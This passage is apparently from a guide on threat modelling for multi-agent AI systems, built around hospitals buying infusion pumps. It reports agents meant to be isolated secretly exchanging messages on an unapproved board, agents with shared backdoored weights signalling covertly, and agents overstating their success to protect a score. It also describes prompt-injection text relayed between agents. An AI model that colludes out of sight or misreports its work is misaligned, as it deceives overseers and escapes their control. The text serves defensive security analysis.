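Ko and colleagues observe that traditional threat modelling assumes a stable set of components. It fails when agents join while the system runs. They point out that attackers have tried to place models with hidden backdoors on Hugging Face, where developers download models. A system that recruits agents automatically could give a task to one of these models without anyone having vetted it.

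Yang and colleagues' audit of 44 works found that nearly all fix the membership in advance, and that testing usually begins after the agents have been admitted. The results therefore provide little evidence about how members enter, how trust changes or how the system removes someone's access. Only 18 of the works state exactly how many principals took part. Without that number, a reader can't compare a result with a bound such as n ≥ 3f + 1.

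A threat model with a fixed list of members can still be wrong about what those members can reach. In the summer of 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged messages on an unapproved shared board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the research nonprofit METR, and Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. The investigators relied heavily on one of the models involved to read the records, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), so the details are less certain than the fact that the agents were in contact.

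If a threat model treats agents as separate attackers, each with only its own view, undetected contact between them makes them a coalition. The hospitals should therefore be suspicious if a document like theirs sets a limit on dishonest members but no rule for joining, or calls agents "isolated" with no record that anyone tried to pass a message between them.

### Failures that a single agent would also show

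A group of agents may fail for reasons unrelated to their interaction. Yang and colleagues distinguish four ways interaction can contribute to a failure, and each needs its own comparison.

| Contribution of interaction | Example in the pump purchase | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | an agent obeys planted text whether it works alone or in a group | give one agent the same task; the failure rate hardly changes |
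| Makes the failure worse | planted text triggers an order more often when one agent relays it to another | give one agent the same task; the failure rate falls |
| Creates the failure by combining parts | two harmless-looking passages, read by two agents, add up to an instruction | test each passage alone, then both together |
| Defines the failure | two hospitals secretly coordinate their proposals | keep the group, and cut or change the link between the two |

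For the first two, the comparison comes down to a subtraction:

effect of interaction = (failure rate of the group) − (failure rate of a single agent)

The model, tools, task and attack have to be the same on both sides of the comparison. In the experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues, where a second agent relayed the planted request, the effect of interaction was 16.7 percentage points, and most of the failure would have occurred without it.

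Using several agents can also reduce leakage. In *AgentLeak*, it lowered leakage in final answers by 16 points, although the multi-agent figure alone seems to show that using several agents is dangerous.

Yang and colleagues checked how many of the 44 works make such comparisons. Of the 21 that study a failure a single agent might also show, only six compare the group with a single agent, and *AgentLeak* is one of the six. The other 15 show that an attack works on a group, but a reader can't tell whether the group made it any easier. Another 36 works study failures that have no single-agent version, such as collusion, and 12 of those vary the relation between the agents. (The two sets overlap, since some works study both kinds.)

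Detailed records don't replace a comparison. Twenty works examined complete records of what the agents did, but only one reported which events depended on which. A record may show that one agent received planted text, another changed the shared memory and a third placed an order, without showing that the first event caused the third. Yang and colleagues recommend testing the suspected path by replaying the run with one part removed. The hospitals could replay a discussion without the catalogue passage and see whether the agents still place the order. They would have to do this many times, because LLM agents may act differently from one run to the next even with the same setup.

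By the audit's classification, 34 of the 44 works include an attacker who is a member of the group, but only ten include one who runs shared infrastructure. The hospitals would therefore find fewer published results for the test rows about the coordinator company and the aggregation server, and would have to do more of that testing themselves.

If a paper reports a "multi-agent vulnerability" in which the attack enters through one agent, but gives no single-agent figure, its title is broader than the experiment supports.

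### What practical guides ask for

Most practitioners will start from a published guide, such as the *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks. The guide takes OWASP's earlier list of threats to agents, applies it to systems in which several agents work together, and organises the threats using the MAESTRO framework.

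*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced MAESTRO because older methods don't address systems that learn or agents that interact. MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers: the model, the data, the software framework, the infrastructure, monitoring, security, and the surrounding marketplace of agents. Each layer has its own list of threats. An author first lists every component of the system, then assigns each one to a layer.

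This catches parts of a system that a list of attackers might miss, such as monitoring tools, whose logs can leak private data. But sorting threats by component may not show who would carry them out. For example, Huang lists copying a model through repeated queries as a threat to the data layer, but doesn't distinguish a pump maker, which would need the queries, from a hospital, which already has the weights.

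The full MAESTRO process includes a step for threat actors, which should take an hour or two for a multi-agent system. It lists compromised fellow agents, malicious orchestrators and hostile outside agents for these systems. All three are active, so the list leaves out passive attackers such as a truthful but inquisitive hospital or a network provider that only reads. The 30-minute *Quickstart* version covers business context, layers, trust boundaries, top threats and countermeasures, and has no separate step for describing an attacker.

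| Guide | What the author writes down | Attackers it names | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO, full process | components by layer, threat actors, trust boundaries | compromised peers, malicious orchestrators, hostile outside agents, suppliers of bad components | observers and curious members |
| MAESTRO, 30-minute version | context, layers, boundaries, threats, countermeasures | none in a step of its own | any position the author doesn't think of |
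| Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt | threats, each with a route and a scenario | members that misreport in valid roles, agents with backdoored models, attackers who split a task between agents | observers and curious members, and what an attacker knows |

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt compare the OWASP guide with research on multi-agent security. They propose 17 classes of threat and judge that the guide omits ten and only partly covers the other seven. Several would matter to the hospitals. An uncompromised agent may overstate its success to protect its score, and agents built on the same backdoored weights may be able to signal to each other secretly. A defence can also do damage, for instance when a filter cleaning a message removes context that the recipient needed.

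Some of their classes have no attacker, such as a task that changes meaning as it passes from agent to agent. These belong in a list of things that can go wrong, but an author who copies them into a threat model still has to decide whether they count as attacks and, if so, against whom.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats. OWASP's list of agent threats scored highest, at 65.3% overall. The frameworks scored lowest on the unpredictability of agents, averaging 1.231 on a three-point scale, and next lowest on data leakage, averaging 1.340.

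According to the abstract, no framework covers most of any category, which seems to contradict the 65.3%. Both can be true if the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is a share of the maximum. The leader would then average 1.96, just below the survey's minimum of 2, and a framework that ignored every threat would still get 33%. A generative AI drafted the threats, about 1,700 at first, and one certified professional did the initial review. The categories describe mechanisms, such as memory poisoning, so a high score doesn't show the hospitals whether a framework covers curious members.

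The hospitals can use the MAESTRO lists to find threats they have overlooked, then add each one to their attacker table and fill in who could carry it out, from where and with what power. The OWASP guide's examples need the same treatment, because MAESTRO's *Case Studies* describes them as plausible scenarios, not accounts of real incidents.

### Whether formal attackers are realistic

A hospital's security officer might object that half of the attackers in this table don't exist, because nobody is going to intercept every message between seven hospitals over the price of some infusion pumps. A pump maker that wants to know a hospital's budget will phone the purchasing department, buy a stolen password or take a manager to lunch. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt point to xz Utils, a widely used piece of free software, where the attackers manipulated the human maintainer and didn't need to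 break any cryptography.

The objection is right about priorities. *MATRA* (2026), a method for assessing the risks of a particular agent system, starts from the assets and the harm that would follow from losing them. It then uses attack trees, diagrams of the different routes to a harm, to judge how likely each one is. Suppose a pump maker could learn hospital A's budget from an employee (a 10% chance), by coaxing the agent (5%) or by intercepting traffic (1%). If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

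1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 15.4%

Closing the interception route lowers this only to 14.5%, while closing the employee route lowers it to 6%. Proofs about network traffic would therefore be a poor use of a hospital's entire security budget.

But the 1% is low because the traffic is encrypted. If the hospitals dropped encryption because nobody seems to attack the traffic, interception could become the easiest route. The figures depend on the defences already in place, because attackers choose among routes by how much effort and money each takes.

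Cheap attacks also often put the attacker in one of the formal positions. Someone who buys a stolen password for hospital D's agent becomes a participant and can do whatever a dishonest hospital D could do. The median rule limits the damage however they got in. A threat model can therefore include a Byzantine participant to cover every thief, bribed employee and faulty program that might control that agent, without forecasting how people behave.

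The reply works only for attacks that pass through the system. If a manager mentions the budget over lunch, the pump maker learns it even though no guarantee in the table has failed. The hospitals should add that route to the table, mark it out of scope for the agents, and name the person at each hospital responsible for it.
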